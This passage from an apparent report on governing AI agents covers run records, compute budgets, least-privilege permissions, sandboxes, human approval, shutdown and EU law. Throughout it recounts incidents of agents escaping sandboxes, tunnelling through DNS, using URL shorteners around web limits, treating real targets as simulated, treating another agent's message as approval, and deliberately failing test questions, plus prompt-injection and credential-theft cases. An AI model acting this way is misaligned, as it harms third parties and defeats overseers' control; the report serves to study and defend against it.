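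OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted more facts. He agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also apologised, saying "We should have handled our responsibilities better" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). The government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

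A flaw in the portal made the breach possible, so Services Australia could also have prevented it by fixing the flaw. That doesn't excuse OpenAI, but a court might consider it when setting damages.

More cases have come out since. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Claude models sent police a false tip in a murder case and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US government website. Anthropic considers these less serious than the earlier incidents. The Trump administration then required AI companies to notify anyone their models had affected.

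#### A rule with an exception

The cases support holding whoever grants an agent access responsible first for what the agent does with it. In most of them, they could have prevented the harm with a simple check or a clearer instruction. This works less well when an agent gets around a limit that the deployer set properly, as OpenAI's agents did, because the deployer no longer controls the access. In those cases, responsibility should move to the developer or to whoever supplied the barrier that failed.

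In the original example, the company would answer first for damage in run C because it chose to connect the agent to the internet. If the agent escaped from the closed sandbox in run B, the developer and the sandbox's supplier would have to explain how. The AISI results suggest that the developer should also pay for part of the damage in run C if its model misuses access much more often than comparable models.

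### What a run record should contain

None of this can work unless someone can establish what the settings were. For run C, an investigator would need at least the following.

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Model version, and any safeguards switched off | Whether the developer's usual protections were running |
| Effort setting, tokens used and how the count treats resent text | Whether the agent had more compute than the developer had tested |
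| Instructions and list of tools | What the company asked for and what the agent could reach |
| Permissions, with the result of a connection test | Whether the agent had access that nobody intended |
| Approvals, with the time and the person who gave them | Whether anyone agreed to the login |
| Every action and its result, with times | What the agent did to the other firm's server |

The connection test matters because a record of intended permissions can be wrong. In Anthropic's case, that record would have shown no internet access for an agent that had it. The record should also include the scaffold's summaries and the original text they replaced. Infobae reports that Mythos 5 concluded its plan was sound partly because of its own progress notes, and an investigator who has only those notes can't see what they left out.

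Storing a run's text costs little. At about four bytes per token, all the text in run C would take up some 200 megabytes, and much less if the scaffold stores repeated text only once. But it is expensive to search as many records as a developer holds. According to Information Age, OpenAI has been spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts after finding that its first search had missed an incident. A program scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the program flagged.

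A company's own records also need an outside check. Ansari lists deployers that lie about which model they are running among the threats governance must address, and cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues for cloud providers to keep records as well. An injured party's logs can also help. Services Australia checked its own to confirm that the agent had done only what OpenAI reported. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned its agents had attacked Hugging Face when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

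Outside investigators need more than the transcripts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR also proposes interviewing staff and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. For now, companies largely decide what outsiders can see. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excluded May, when the agents first left messages for one another.

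Fuller records also reduce users' privacy. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. A log of run C would contain the company's code and perhaps its passwords, so the scaffold should at least remove any passwords before storing the log.

### Why reasoning text isn't enough

Reasoning text is valuable and seems to be the best evidence of why an agent acted. OpenAI's monitors, which read this text, weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In Anthropic's tests, the reasoning text showed that Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real, which a list of its actions might not have shown.

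However, the deployer often can't see the model's reasoning, since some developers hide it from customers. In a poster, Caparelli Piochi argues that hidden reasoning makes agents harder to audit, and that even visible reasoning doesn't reliably reflect how the model reached its decision. Caparelli Piochi proposes that companies log reasoning in regulated uses of AI, which would give auditors access to it but wouldn't make it more reliable. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, a monitor reading the model's reasoning missed most of the questions that the model deliberately got wrong.

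The text can also be ambiguous even when it is complete. While preparing to publish a malicious software package, Mythos 5 wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because its computer's calendar showed 2026. An investigator could read this as an honest mistake or as an excuse. Anthropic says the model believed it was in a simulation. AISI examined similar reasoning in a separate case and found that Mythos 5 often treated real targets as simulated to justify its actions. Infobae reports that the model called the project's maintainers part of the simulation but described other users in the same conversation as real people.

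The model's belief made no difference to the damage suffered by the owners of the 15 systems that ran the package. Anthropic itself says that, whatever the model believed, the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

An agent's reasoning text can record an approval that no human gave. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent stopped because it doubted it was authorised to run code on the company's systems. It then read a message from another agent telling it to go ahead, noted that authorisation had arrived, and continued. An investigator who read only the reasoning might conclude that someone at OpenAI had approved the attack. To rule that out, the investigator would need a separate log of human approvals.

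## Limits on compute per run

A limit on compute can interrupt an agent's run while harm can still be prevented, whereas records help an investigator after the harm is done. Providers already offer many such limits, mostly to help customers control their bills. In *Budgets*, a tutorial for Anthropic's platform, Avilla (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that retries an unreliable test until morning and a customer who learns of it from the invoice.

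A company can use its own limits to control its agents and staff, but if the company itself wants to do harm, only limits set by the provider will hinder it.

### Effort ceilings and token budgets

An effort ceiling limits how much a model reasons at each step, but not how many steps it takes, so an agent at low effort can still run all night. Organisations can set such a ceiling for staff who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 gets most of its gain in capability by the high effort level, and the top level often adds little. Most users of that model would therefore lose little under a ceiling at high effort, but it also wouldn't limit the model's capabilities much.

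A general rule about effort levels would be hard to write because providers don't share a scale. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort* is the guide to a software library that connects to several companies' models. The library offers six effort levels and translates them into a different parameter for each provider.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token budget for a whole series of tool calls. The deployer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens, and the model receives a running countdown so that it can wrap up in time. Anthropic calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap", since the model may overrun to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt. A new message from the user, even just "Continue", starts a fresh budget, although earlier text still in the context currently counts against it. The only enforced token limit is still the one on each response.

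### Steps, time and money

The cap on tool-using turns in Anthropic's agent kit limits compute only roughly. One turn can include several tool calls, and late turns usually process more text than early ones. In some setups, if a message is waiting when the run reaches its cap, the count starts again.

Docker's *Budget*, the software company's guide to limits in its agent runner, gives an example that caps a run at 50 cents, 100,000 tokens and 10 minutes. The run stops when it crosses any of these caps, and the user sees which one. The 10 minutes include only the time agents spend working. Time limits are easy to understand, but they allow more computation as hardware gets faster.

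Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a firmer limit, for agents that run on Anthropic's own servers. The deployer sets a maximum cost in dollars when it starts the session. Anthropic prices the tokens, web searches and running time at its public rates, and checks the total before each request to the model. Once the total reaches the cap, every agent in the session pauses before its next request. Requests already in progress finish, so the final cost can slightly exceed the cap. All the agents in a session share one budget, so handing work to sub-agents doesn't avoid the cap.

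### Limits on accounts and simultaneous agents

Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists preventing misuse as one purpose of the company's limits on customers. On the lowest of three standard tiers, a customer can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 2 million input tokens a minute and receive up to 400,000 output tokens. Cached input doesn't count toward the limit, so a customer with 80% of its input in the cache can send 10 million tokens a minute. A single agent uses tokens far more slowly than that, so these limits mainly restrain customers who run many agents at once.

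Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500 on its lowest tier, $1,000 on the next, and $200,000 on the third. Customers with individually arranged terms have no cap. New customers may start with lower limits until they have a history of use. A customer who reaches the cap loses access until the next month unless Anthropic agrees to a higher limit.

Customers can also set monthly limits. OpenAI's *Spend limits* says that OpenAI blocks requests only if the customer has turned on enforcement. Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a similar spending cap, and Mistral also limits tokens per month.

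Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a Claude Code feature in which a script directs many agents. Up to 16 agents work at once by default, and users can set this limit anywhere from 1 to 256. Changing it affects how fast the work gets done more than how much compute it uses. A separate limit of 1,000 agents per run restricts total compute only loosely, since a run would use 2 billion tokens if each agent used 2 million.

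### Log, alert, pause or stop

When a run reaches a limit, the software can respond in several ways:

| Response | Example | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Anthropic records a session's usage and cost whenever it goes idle | It continues when there is more work |
| Alert | OpenAI notifies the customer when spending passes a chosen amount | It continues |
| Pause | Anthropic's session budget | It waits until someone changes or removes the cap |
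| Stop | Docker's run budget | It ends |

An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform*, a guide to managing these settings through code, tells customers to define a response for each threshold. Claude Code shows a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens, but the run continues. Anthropic's ultracode mode plans large workflows automatically and turns this warning off. An organisation's effort ceiling still applies in ultracode mode but doesn't disable the mode.

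When a long run reaches its cap, pausing it is usually better than stopping it. Anthropic keeps the session's history and sandbox, so the agent can continue where it left off. A sudden stop could leave a live database half updated. But a pause doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the run, because with Anthropic's session budgets, work resumes automatically when the cap is raised, and a script can raise it as easily as a person. The deployer also needs to make sure the agent can't access the credentials for changing the cap.

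### A review point at 2.5 million tokens

Suppose a company logs every run, sends an alert when a run reaches 1 million tokens, pauses it for review every 2.5 million tokens, and stops it at 50 million.

The company first has to decide whether to count text again each time it is resent to the model. With 2,000 new tokens per turn, a run reaches 2.5 million tokens after about 50 turns if resent text counts. If only new text counts, as in Anthropic's task budgets, it takes 1,250 turns. In the rest of this example, resent text counts.

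Some attacks would finish before the first pause for review. At 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours on AISI's cyber tasks, so they can complete many shorter attacks without a pause. Reviewers would have more chances to catch longer attacks. The Last Ones took at least 30 million tokens, so an agent attempting it would be paused at least 11 times before finishing, and the first pause would come when it had used less than a tenth of its tokens.

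The same review point would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. For example, the GPT-5 agent that DeltaML-Bench tested on research code used enough tokens that it would have been paused about six times per task.

Providers don't seem to publish how many tokens their customers' runs use, so the shares in the next table are invented. The table assumes 10,000 ordinary runs a month and five harmful ones, four of which pass 2.5 million tokens. It also assumes that each paused run gets one 15-minute review.

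| Ordinary runs that pass 2.5 million tokens | Ordinary runs paused | Total review time | Ordinary runs paused per harmful run caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 26 hours | 25 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 251 hours | 250 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 1,001 hours | 1,000 |

One person could do the reviews in the first row in under a week. The reviews in the third row would take about six people working full-time, and they might well start approving runs without reading them, because there are 1,000 ordinary runs for every harmful one.

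Anthropic suggests that deployers start with a task budget at the 99th percentile of their past token use. A review point set there would pause about 1% of runs, as in the first row. However, this limit is based on the deployer's normal use, which may have little to do with what is dangerous. If the deployer's ordinary jobs are very long, the 99th percentile could be 50 million tokens.

### How a fixed cap loosens

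AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens. If that continued from today's 2 hours, the horizon at the same budget after t months would be

h(t) = 2 × 2^(t/4.7) hours,

or about 12 hours after a year. The company's review point would stay at 2.5 million tokens, but an agent could complete much longer attacks before reaching it.

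Efficiency explains part of this. An agent that needs half as many tokens per step can take twice as many steps under the same cap. Newer models also make fewer mistakes and solve tasks that earlier ones couldn't, so they can do more under the same cap even when token use per task stays the same.

To keep the horizon at 2 hours, the company would have to keep lowering the cap. If the horizon grows as tokens to the power 0.65, the exponent calculated earlier, cutting it from about 12 hours back to 2 would take

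(12/2)^(1/0.65) ≈ 16

times fewer tokens, which puts the review point at about 160,000. This extends the estimate well below the budgets AISI used, so the exact figure means little. But at 2,000 new tokens per turn, the company would be pausing runs after about 12 turns. Ordinary jobs would probably need fewer tokens by then too, though newer models haven't saved tokens consistently so far.

Falling prices loosen caps in dollars further, and price rises tighten them.

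### OpenAI's long-running model

A run's length can also change what reviewers need to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, then paused access when it behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed.

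In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public project it was working on called for a post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, the model got past a security scanner through a series of steps. OpenAI was concerned that each step in such a series can look acceptable on its own.

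OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rely on checking actions one at a time, so it built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence for signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI had also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and trained the model to retain them better.

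OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of cases where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. OpenAI gives no catch rate, and the replays didn't always lead to the same behaviour, so it's hard to tell how much the monitor helps. A monitor also protects only the runs it covers, and the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach ran without one.

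A time limit of under an hour would probably have prevented the GitHub post, but it would also have ruled out most of the work the model was built for. A monitor that responds to what an agent does interferes less with long, harmless runs. But OpenAI's monitor alerts the user, so it is suited to an agent that departs from the user's wishes, and it offers little protection against a user who intends harm.

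### Ways round a limit

The simplest way to avoid a limit on each run is to split the work across several runs. In Docker's agent runner, a new session starts with a fresh budget, and restarting the program resets the count. Anthropic lets a deployer attach a dollar cap to a recurring job, but the cap applies separately to each session the job starts. At the company with a review point at 2.5 million tokens, 20 runs of 2.4 million tokens each would use 48 million without pausing for review. If the agent saves its files and notes, each run can continue from the last.

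A cap on each customer's total usage closes this gap within one account, because all 20 runs count toward it. But the right cap is hard to choose. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run against AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, so even a cap of $500 a month would allow two runs at that cost. A cap low enough to prevent one such attack would also cut off many ordinary businesses.

Someone can also spread the work over many accounts, which Ansari includes among the threats that governance must address. Low starting limits for new customers make this slower, and identity checks make it harder. Others have proposed "know your customer" checks for cloud companies, and Ansari discusses extending them to inference. They would be harder to apply to inference than to training, since providers receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software.

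These limits don't bind someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, because they can remove any cap in the scaffold. Hardware costs limit large operations, but a few long runs may be affordable. Per-run limits don't solve this problem, so the developer has to consider the possibility of uncapped runs before publishing the weights.

Providers also can't tell what a run is for from its token count. A company searching its own software for flaws may use as many tokens as an attacker searching someone else's. A provider can use the count to decide when to examine what an agent has been doing, though this gives the customer less privacy.

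A developer could deal with drift by setting the review point from each new model's capability curve. For the hypothetical model that crosses a 20% danger threshold at about 14 million tokens, a first review at 10 million would come early enough, and one at 2.5 million would interrupt people unnecessarily. A more capable model would need an earlier review. Both the curve and the review point would hold only for the tools and scaffold tested. Applying the stricter limit only to runs that involve cybersecurity or biology would spare most users, but a classifier would have to recognise those runs correctly.

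### What limits cost ordinary users

A spending limit that covers a whole organisation can do more damage than the run it stops, because one runaway agent can use up the monthly allowance and cut off every other service the organisation runs on the same provider. OpenAI warns that hard spending limits can interrupt live services. It also lets customers set separate limits for each project, which confines the interruption to that project.

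Pauses delay work, especially when no reviewer is available. If an agent pauses for review in the evening and its reviewer returns in the morning, the company loses a night's work. Six such pauses could delay a job by most of a week. Frequent false alarms add to the delay. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often, but hasn't published a false-alarm rate.

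Advisory limits can cause problems that are harder to notice. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that a model given far too small a budget may refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. A user who doesn't know about the budget could easily conclude that the model can't do the work.

Limits on compute per run mostly burden people with long jobs, including security teams whose defensive work looks much like an attack. A deployer that sets review points for its own agents can reduce this burden, because it knows how long its jobs usually take and can have someone ready to review them. A provider that set one low token cap for all its customers would interrupt many more legitimate jobs, and anyone determined to avoid it could split the work or use an open-weight model.

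## Limits on tools and permissions

A token cap stops long runs whether or not they are harmful, but an agent with the right password can do serious damage in a short run. Limits on tools and permissions restrict what the agent can reach. Most follow the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that each person or program should have only the access its task requires.

### An invoice agent that can't pay

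Suppose a company wants an agent to reconcile 500 supplier invoices a month. For each invoice, the agent finds the purchase order and the bank payment, compares the amounts and reports any mismatch. The company could simply give the agent an accountant's login. That would take minutes to set up, but the agent could then also pay invoices, change a supplier's bank details and delete records. Under least privilege, the company would set up something like this:

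| Resource | Access | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and purchase orders | Read only | Altering an order to match a false invoice |
| Supplier records | Read only | Redirecting payments to another account |
| Bank transactions | A daily export, with no login to the bank | Making any payment |
| Reconciliation report | Create and edit, but not delete | Erasing earlier results |
| Code interpreter | In a sandbox without internet access | Sending the accounts elsewhere |
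| Email | None | Contacting suppliers or outsiders |
| Login to the accounting system | A token that expires after an hour | Using the access after the job ends |

Suppose one invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a new account at once and email the supplier list to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent with the accountant's login might carry out both instructions, but the restricted agent can't carry out either, even if it treats them as genuine.

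The hidden text could still cause the agent to report a false invoice as matched, and an employee who trusts the report might pay it. Least privilege prevents the agent from making payments itself, but the agent can still influence the people who make them. An ordinary program that compares the bank details on each invoice with the supplier's record would catch this particular fraud.

The restrictions also prevent the agent from asking a supplier for a missing invoice or correcting an error it has found. If 4% of invoices have a problem, an employee has 20 to sort out each month, which is manageable. For an agent whose job is to make changes, such as one that maintains a live website, the same restrictions would rule out most of the work.

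### Lists of tools and write permissions

The scaffold enforces a list of allowed tools outside the model, so hidden text that manipulates the model cannot override the list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which the company's coding agent can freely use tools that only read or search. The agent can also freely edit files inside the project folder, because version control lets the user review those edits. An automated checker reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

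Such lists often fail because an entry is too broad. For example, a rule that lets an agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule for shell commands by June 2026. The figure it gives is 5% for rules that allow every command and 43% for rules that allow a whole programming language, which permit nearly as much. Auto mode ignores these broad rules. A narrow list is safer but needs more upkeep, and as the Lean experiments showed, an agent may find a substitute for a missing tool.

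An agent's write permissions limit what it can change. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, lets users share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without deletion. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a shortcut inside a permitted folder can lead to a file outside it, so the software has to follow the shortcut before it checks the permission.

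Read-only access also doesn't protect secrets. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included routine set-up steps, along with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, Anthropic's defences against hidden instructions had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking the agent's access to either the credentials file or the outside address would have stopped the theft.

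### Credentials

An agent can't leak a password it never receives. In Cowork, the user's passwords stay in the computer's password store, and the agent gets a separate token with narrower rights for each session. An administrator can cancel that token without locking the user out.

Expiry limits how long a stolen token works, but an hour is long enough to copy a supplier list. Long jobs may also outlast short-lived tokens. If the scaffold renews the token automatically, the job can continue, but expiry no longer limits the run.

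Agents can also obtain more access than anyone intended. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the change. Another agent hit a login error during a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Restricting an agent's token does little good if the agent can find a permanent one in a nearby file. OpenAI reduced the standing privileges in its research systems after the Hugging Face breach, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

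### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the damage from any mistake or attack inside it. Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands read files but write only within the project, and blocks network access by default. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system and can access only the folders the user shares. Anthropic chose this stronger barrier for Cowork because office workers are less likely than programmers to understand a shell command they have to approve.

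A product's sandbox may cover only part of the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, while the agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) run directly on the user's computer. To restrict those too, the deployer has to put the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

Stronger isolation can make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. The first version of Cowork ran the entire agent in a virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside the machine and left code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Their administrators can retrieve activity logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring.

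In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software has held up, while the parts the company built itself have failed. Three flaws reported in Claude Code let a malicious project run code before the user had said whether they trusted the folder.

OpenAI's recent tests weaken the case for trusting established sandboxing software. The company had teams of its strongest models attack copies of its research systems. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents escaped from virtual machines. They also found a way for isolated agents to communicate, by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. These agents had a lot of compute and explicit orders to break out, so an ordinary coding agent is much less likely to do the same. But barriers that stopped earlier models may not stop these. OpenAI's *Managing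 frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain its most capable models.

### Network access

Network limits can keep stolen data from leaving and stop an agent from attacking other people's systems. The usual method is to list the sites an agent may contact and block the rest.

A permitted site may offer more functions than the deployer intended. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of permitted sites included them. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could exploit this with a malicious file in the user's folder. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Restricting Claude's own credentials wouldn't have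 helped, because Claude was using the attacker's. Anthropic now rejects any request from Cowork that doesn't carry the session's own token.

Agents also find indirect ways around limits. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Claude models used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of their web tools. OpenAI had closed most connections between its research systems and the internet but kept some for logging, measurement and authentication. Its test agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

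Complete disconnection would close these routes, but it is expensive. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said physically separating data centres from the internet would require research teams at sites around the world. He doubted that the extra security was worth it. For a single deployed agent, the effect of disconnection depends on the task. The invoice agent would work just as well offline, but an agent that researches current prices couldn't do its job.

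### How carefully people approve actions

Human approval works only if the person reads and understands the request. Anthropic reported in an earlier post that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic commissioned a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software showed a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

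The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better on code they care about. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with auto mode as the default. But the testers refused so few dangerous commands that developers could be several times as careful and still miss most of them.

Auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Requiring the human testers' approval as well would have made almost no difference, because they blocked only six commands that the checker missed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

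The checker did worse on less obvious cases. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, it missed 17%. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises Anthropic usage data showing that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. Monitoring agents this way becomes harder as they write longer commands or work in teams.

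The increase doesn't necessarily mean that people come to trust the agent more. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's study, points out that Claude Code used to ask for approval by default, so some users may simply have been slow to change a setting they never liked. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

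Sandboxes can greatly reduce the number of permission prompts. The deployer specifies which folders and network addresses the agent can reach, and the user no longer has to approve each command within those limits (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic reports an 84% reduction in prompts, which would mean a user does about six times as much work between prompts. The figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

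There is some evidence that people consider larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Many of the rejected plans probably have nothing to do with safety, because a plan gives people more to disagree with. But the rejections show that users aren't approving everything by reflex. If the invoice agent takes six actions per invoice, asking for approval of each action would produce 3,000 prompts a month. Asking an employee to decide only the 20 mismatches is a much better use of their attention.

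### Shutdown

If the other controls fail, a person or an automated rule has to stop the agent. Auto mode stops it after the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, then hands control to the user, or ends the run if no user is available. Long runs may reach the 20-block limit even when the agent does nothing wrong. In Anthropic's tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, or about 20 in every 5,000.

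Since August 2026, when OpenAI's monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have had 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around the limits on its tools. It had to identify who wrote a blog post, and its search tool returned nothing useful. It discovered that the system for looking up internet addresses (DNS) forwarded queries to the internet, and used this to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert soon afterwards. The automatic shutdown failed, and someone stopped the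 run by hand about two and a half hours later.

If the 30-minute rule covered this run, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. The long-running model that posted its results on GitHub took only an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox. Shutdown also can't retrieve data that an agent has already sent. A deployer that relies on shutdown should regularly test both the automatic stop and how quickly staff respond.

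### Different safeguards for different customers

Developers can also vary an agent's limits by customer. Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards for different users, and OpenAI restricts access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities. Developers can then help a security team write attacks to test its own software without offering the same help to everyone.

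Restricting access can also give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage for general release. The company expects to release models of similar ability more widely once defenders have strengthened critical systems.

To decide who qualifies, a developer can ask for proof of identity, an employer's confirmation and evidence that the customer is authorised to test particular systems, but intentions are much harder to check. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten are attackers. A process that rejects 90% of attackers and 5% of legitimate applicants would admit one attacker and turn away about 500 legitimate users. Independent researchers and small firms would probably find it hardest to supply the paperwork.

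Those who qualify depend on the developer's continued approval. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, a brief item on a news aggregator, reports that some researchers said they had lost their access under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. A security team that builds its work around a restricted model could lose access in the middle of a job.

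Checking customers also doesn't protect against someone who steals an approved account or tricks its owner, as Anthropic's researcher did with the pasted prompt. So the more permissive version of a model still needs limits on what it can reach. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, but controls outside the model can remain in place. A customer who trains away a model's refusals would still be subject to the provider's network limits, as long as the model stays on the provider's servers.

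### The pauses of 2026

Developers placed the strictest limits of 2026 on their own research. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then assessed the remaining jobs individually. In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting for safer environments. OpenAI says the new requirements caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

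After the DNS incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models. It resumed them on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had reached the chatbot.

The other models returned under stricter conditions. They no longer have live internet access during training, and practise browsing on a stored copy of the web instead. OpenAI also has large teams of agents continuously attack its containment. It uses the results in its safety cases, the arguments it relies on to decide whether training can go ahead. Before training resumed, these agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors.

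OpenAI says it will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be. Without a published standard, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI restores access too early. The company's fixes also need independent checks. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

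Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in the summer and doesn't seem to have announced that they have resumed. In October, it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations, and says the restriction will last until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It has dropped some public tests or moved them offline. Its new tools for blocking unsafe behaviour stopped all the incidents it had reported, though those were cases it already knew about.

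Restrictions on evaluations also make it harder to find out how a model behaves. An offline test can't fully reproduce the faulty websites and real people that customers' agents will still encounter on the live web. Before restoring access, a developer could run a few closely watched tests on sites whose owners have agreed to take part.

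## Rules that attach duties to settings

Companies chose nearly all the limits described so far and can loosen them whenever they interfere with business. A law could make some of these limits compulsory. EU rules already mention tools and inference compute, but they place the duties on the model's developer. A deployer that raises an agent's budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, or gives it a working password, usually doesn't have to tell anyone.

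### Tools as a reason to regulate a model

A model can come under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk without passing the training-compute threshold. The European Commission can designate it individually if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. Recital 111 gives examples of what the Commission should consider, including the number of users and the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". The binding criteria are in Annex XIII. In its FAQ on the Act, the Commission cites point (e) of that annex for its view that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

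The Commission could therefore designate a model trained with 10^24 FLOP because it performs like a much larger one when it works as an agent. That would cover some of the models that the threshold misses because they gain capability from inference.

The criterion is awkward to apply, though, because a model has no tools until somebody connects them. The Lean experiments showed that what a model can do depends heavily on which tools it has, so the Commission has to decide which ones to count. Counting only the tools a developer sells with the model will miss those that customers add, but if the Commission counts every tool someone could connect, nearly any capable model might qualify. A sensible compromise would be to count the tools customers commonly use, although public data on tool use is still poor.

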